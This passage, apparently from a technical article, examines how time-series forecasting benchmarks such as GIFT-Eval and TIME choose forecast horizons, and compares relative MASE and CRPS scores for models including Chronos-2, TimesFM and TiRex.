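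GIFT-Eval also contains M4's 24,000 quarterly series. On these, CRPS relative to the seasonal naive forecast was 0.95 for the naive forecast, 0.80 for an automatic version of Theta (a simple statistical method) and 0.79 for the large Moirai model. Each figure averages eight quarters, so a method that was good at three months and poor at two years could score the same as one with the opposite pattern.

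Researchers still use these groups. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) reports GIFT-Eval results for short, medium and long forecasts and for each sampling interval. Its model accepts at most 4,096 past values of the series it forecasts. This covers eleven years of daily data, 171 days of hourly data or about eleven hours of ten-second data, so a fixed number of steps limits how much time the past data can cover, as well as the horizon.

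### TIME

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks that use the same horizon, such as 720 steps, for very different data. Their benchmark, TIME, has 50 new datasets and 98 tasks. They chose each horizon according to how people would use the forecast, drawing on their own knowledge of each field and suggestions from a language model, Gemini 3 Pro.

Their instructions to the model define the short horizon by the immediate decision and the medium horizon by one or more of the main cycles in the data. The long horizon has to be far enough ahead to be useful but still predictable. For the number of free parking spaces, recorded every 15 minutes, their example horizons are 1 to 4 hours, one day and one week. For hourly wind speed, they are 12 to 24 hours, three days and one week, on the grounds that hourly wind is unpredictable beyond a week.

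Limiting the horizons makes scores more relevant to users, but it also builds a judgement about predictability into the test. If the one-week limit for wind is too strict, the benchmark cannot show that a model forecasts well at ten days. The limits also exclude the horizons at which error would be largest.

One group of datasets nearly allows the comparison that M4 does not. Qiao and colleagues used records of ocean currents off Australia at four sampling intervals, with the same horizons of three hours, one day and three days for each. The table gives the scores of Chronos-2, a later model than the Chronos above, as a fraction of the seasonal naive forecast's scores, averaged over the three horizons.

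| Sampling interval | Steps in three days | Relative MASE | Relative CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 864 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 10 minutes | 432 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 15 minutes | 288 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 20 minutes | 216 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The number of steps varies fourfold, and neither score rises or falls steadily with it. We would expect this if clock time mattered more than the number of steps, but the evidence is weak. The records come from different measuring stations, and the 5-minute data contain only one of them. A controlled test would thin a single record to each interval.

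Hourly records of the same kind of data show why the reference should have the same horizon as the forecast. Their horizons are one day, one week and two weeks. The unadjusted MASE of Chronos-2 is 1.06 on these records, compared with 0.60 to 0.75 on the four finer datasets. Relative to the seasonal naive forecast, it is 0.65, almost the same as on the finer datasets, because both the model and the reference were less accurate over the longer horizons.

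Across all 98 tasks, Chronos-2 had the lowest geometric mean of relative MASE, at 0.66, followed by TimesFM 2.5 at 0.67 and TiRex at 0.68. The first version of TimesFM, from 2024, scored 0.79. The top three ranked in the same order by CRPS. Qiao and colleagues average each dataset's results over its horizons, so the results are better for ranking models than for measuring how error grows with the horizon.

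The longest horizons are also tested on the least data. TIME uses test periods that do not overlap, which avoids shared shocks between periods but leaves few of them. The one-week forecasts for 354 car parks in Singapore are tested on a single week. Because all the car parks share that week, a public holiday or heavy rain could affect most of the errors at once.

A forecast may score well at the right horizon and still be poor. Qiao and colleagues show a TimesFM 2.5 forecast that has a MASE of 0.66 but misses all the distinctive spikes in the series. They found that models often predict a nearly flat line for highly variable series and still score well. At a long horizon, a flat line may be the best forecast of the mean or median, because the timing of the spikes is unpredictable. A user who needs to know how high the spikes could go needs the forecast distribution.
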